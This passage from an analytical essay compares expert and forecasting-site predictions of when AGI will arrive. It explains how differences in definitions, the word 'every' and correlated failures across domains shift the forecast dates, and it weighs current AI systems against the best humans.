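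A footnote to the same post instead describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best person, but no longer requires success in every occupation. The 2050 date is for the detailed definition and may not hold for the one in the footnote.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey that began in 2016. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers answered in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. Asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the researchers gave a median date of 2042 for a 50% chance. Asked when it will be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098.

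The forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "general AI system". Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires the system to meet several criteria that at least some humans can meet. One is a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to tell it from a person. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says the definition also involves robotics. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows a median forecast of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters.

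Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contains the forecast closest to the best-human definition. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which it calls "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", will arrive before 2028.

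| Forecast | Human standard | Scope | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation, 90% of tasks | 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
| AI Impacts, task question | "Humans", not specified further | Every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupation question | Human workers | Every occupation | 2098 |
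| Metaculus | Some humans | A short list of tests | September 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Good enough to do the job | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Differences that the wording can explain

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter in most respects than Astral Codex Ten's. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation instead of 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the machine has to beat a very good professional. Its date is also 16 years later, and the difference in wording could account for some of that gap.

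Astral Codex Ten gives one reason a higher human standard might add years. AI may improve more slowly near the top of the human range, because there are fewer examples of work at that level to train on. This is plausible for medicine or law, where AI systems learn largely from human work, but less convincing for chess, where AlphaZero trained by playing against itself.

A condition in a forecasting question can also change the resulting date. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, which has an 80% chance of happening. An overall chance of 50% therefore requires a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The median expert gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between them, the unconditional date is around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians of separate answers.

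Dates for what AI can do also differ from dates for what it actually does. Astral Codex Ten gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. The same person can therefore give dates a decade apart for AI that could do the work and AI that does it without contradiction.

The 56-year gap between AI Impacts' two questions is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, 2042, but the researchers surveyed put it at 2098. The gap was even wider in the 2023 round, with dates of 2047 and 2116.

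The occupation question does not require more than the task question, so its phrasing must have led people to think about the problem differently. "Every occupation" may make people think of priests and politicians, while "every task" suggests the kind of work that AI researchers already test. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, recommends combining the two questions, which seems better than quoting the earlier date alone.

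### Differences that the wording cannot explain

A machine better than top experts at virtually all tasks would come close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, though it might still be too expensive or not yet on sale. Lifland and colleagues think such a machine may well arrive before 2028, over twenty years before the institute's median date. Their earlier date is for the stricter human standard, so most of the gap must come from differences between the forecasters and in their evidence.

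The two forecasts used the same definition, but the evidence changed between them. In November 2026 the research group METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues call this the biggest influence on their new dates. They also forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027.

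The new dates warrant caution. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. Progress on these tests may not carry over to domains where it is hard to say what a good answer is. The article also reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Their date for the superhuman AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount.

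Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Forecasts using the Metaculus definition have also varied. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters used it in 2022 and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, whereas Metaculus forecasters in March 2026 gave a 50% chance by 2032. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, and Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI.

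The Manifold copy of the question shows an expected date in 2036, about four years after the Metaculus median. Forecasters on the two sites might disagree by less than that, because an expected date is a mean, and a few forecasts far in the future can make the mean much later than the median.

Recent results give some reason to trust the earlier dates more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Experts in the institute's own survey, for example, expected the longest software tasks that AI could do with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before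 the survey closed in May. However, a forecaster who was right about the next year of software progress could still be wrong about the last few domains in which people are ahead.

FutureSearch compares only researchers who use similar definitions, close to "most purely cognitive labour", which reduces the problem of wording and makes it easier to see how each person's view has changed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers reactions to METR's report, but those reactions concern several different events. One person expects superintelligence by 2030, and another thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Neither forecast is about when AI will match the best human in every domain.

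### The effect of "every"

Several of these definitions contain the word "every", which can demand much more than it seems to. Imagine a system that has a 99% chance of matching the best human in each of 100 domains. Here 99% is a forecaster's confidence before anyone tests the system, not its score. If the domains are independent, so that the result in one says nothing about the others, the chance that the system matches the best human in all of them is

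0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With a 99% chance of matching the best human in each of 100 domains, the system would fail in one domain on average, and a single failure is enough to miss the best-human definition. To have a 90% chance of matching all 100 records, it would need about a 99.9% chance in each. With 1,000 domains at 99% each, the chance of matching them all falls to about 1 in 23,000.

A definition that allows a few exceptions is far easier to meet. The same system has a better than 99.9% chance of matching the best human in at least 95 of the 100 domains. The forecast date for "virtually all tasks", the wording in Lifland and colleagues' definition, can therefore be much earlier than the date for "all tasks".

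The effect on dates can be large even when forecasters agree about progress in each domain. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of matching the best human in a typical domain by 2030, and the chance that it has not done so halves every two years after that. With 100 independent domains, the chance that it has matched the best human in all of them reaches 50% only when the chance in each is about 99.3%, which takes a little over twelve more years.

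A system that matches the best human could still fail a test by chance. If it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each of 100 tests, it will fail at least one 63% of the time. Testers would need to repeat any test that the system narrowly failed, using new tasks, before concluding that it fell short.

### Why the domains are not independent

The 37% figure is based on the assumption that success in one domain is unrelated to success in another. This is unrealistic for a single AI system, because the same network, with the same training, may work in many domains. If it cannot remember what it learned last week, for example, it may do badly at long legal cases, scientific projects and novels, and fixing its memory would help with all three.

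When failures tend to occur together, the chance of having none is higher. If the 100 domains fall into ten independent groups of ten, and the domains in each group always succeed or fail together, the chance of matching every record is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

If all 100 domains succeed or fail together, the chance of succeeding in all of them is 99%, the highest possible. Each domain still has a 99% chance in these examples, which differ only in how the domains' outcomes are connected.

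Failures can also be negatively correlated. When domains compete for a fixed amount of memory, success in one makes failure in another more likely. In the most extreme case, no two failures occur together. The 1% chances of failure in each of the 100 domains then add up to 100%, so the system is certain to fail in exactly one domain and has no chance of matching every record.

A 99% chance in each domain is therefore compatible with any overall chance from 0 to 99%. Current AI systems probably share many weaknesses, which suggests an overall chance above 37%. But to give a date for "every domain", a forecaster has to estimate how the domains are connected as well as how fast each is improving.

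### Current systems against the best humans

Tests of current systems use very different human standards, and many do not compare the system with the best human. The table gives examples of each kind of comparison.

| Domain | Human standard | Result | Has a machine matched the best human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Highest-rated player | Weakened Leela at about 3050, Carlsen at 2804 | Yes |
| Go | World's top-ranked player | AlphaGo won 3–0 in 2017 | Yes |
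| Predicting protein structure | Every human | AlphaFold does better | Yes |
| Graduate-level science questions | PhD-level experts | Leading models do better | Not shown |
| Software tasks | Time an expert needs | Mythos preview succeeds 80% of the time at about 3 hours | Not shown |
| AI research | Team of the best researchers | Lifland and colleagues expect a match in 2027 | Not yet, on their view |
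| Long-term memory storage | Well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored zero in 2025 | Not in 2025 |

Separate programs achieved the results in chess, Go and protein structure. A system that combined such programs could match all three results, so these domains are not the main obstacle.

The science result comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on it. Beating experts is much more impressive than beating average adults, who would have to guess at most of the questions, but a score for a group of experts is usually an average. If three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, a machine that scores 75% beats their average but not the best of them. Answering set questions is also only part of a scientist's work, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine could match the best scientist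 at research.

METR's software measure records how long a task takes a human expert and how often an AI completes it. A machine that succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks might be better or worse than the best programmer, depending on how often that programmer would succeed with the same tools and time. A rising time horizon shows that machines can handle longer tasks, but to apply the best-human definition, testers would have to give the same tasks to the best people and compare the scores.

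The definition of a superhuman AI researcher directly compares AI with a team of the best human researchers, which is more than the best-human definition requires. Lifland and colleagues say that when they fit their model to METR's estimate, AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth doing, is typically about that of a median researcher in September 2026. This result comes from a model rather than a test, but if it is roughly right, AI was still well short of the best human researchers in at least one important respect.

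The memory score is measured against the lowest human standard in the table. A system that falls below a well-educated adult at storing new memories must also fall below the best human. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score of zero does not show that the strongest current systems have the same weakness.

A low score can also come from the way testers use a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how general-purpose models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A failed test therefore shows that a system did not match the best human under that test's conditions, but the system might do better with another prompt or more time.

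Domains outside these tests are harder to judge. 80,000 Hours describes robotics as lagging, which matters only if the list of domains includes physical work. People have not agreed on a scoring rule for identifying the best novelist or company leader. But a system fails the best-human definition if it clearly falls short in even one domain on the list. If Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research, no system had met the definition by November 2026 for any list that includes research taste.

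The Turing test in the Metaculus criteria, like van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, concerns how closely a system resembles people, not whether it matches their best scores. 80,000 Hours also objects that the Metaculus definition omits long projects and new scientific insights, so a system might satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think AGI already exists. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said such a system exists, another 24.3% expected one within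 two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

The survey also included a question about artificial superintelligence, defined as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% of respondents said this exists. The same respondents gave very different answers when the standard rose from a well-trained human to well above the best experts. The best-human definition sets a human standard between these two, but it is stricter than both because it requires success in every domain.

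People who say that AGI has arrived and people who deny it may therefore agree about what current systems can do. Those who compare systems with a well-trained human across a wide range of tasks can cite science questions and software as evidence that AGI has arrived, while those who require a system to match the best human in every domain can cite AI research as evidence that it has not. GPT-5 was not AGI in 2025 by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, and LeCun rejects the question itself.

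A shared definition does not remove all disagreement. Everyone in the Cybernews survey had the same definition, and most still did not think that AGI exists. This may be partly because "a wide range" and "well-trained" leave much to each person's judgement. A respondent thinking mainly of exam questions may count a system as AGI that someone thinking of months of independent work would reject.

Some answers also conflict with each other. About 23 of the 103 respondents said AGI exists, which implies that current methods are enough to reach it, but only about 20 said they are. So at least three people who said AGI exists gave another answer about methods, perhaps that current ones "might" be enough or that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. In a sample this small, a few such answers noticeably change the percentage who say that AGI has arrived.
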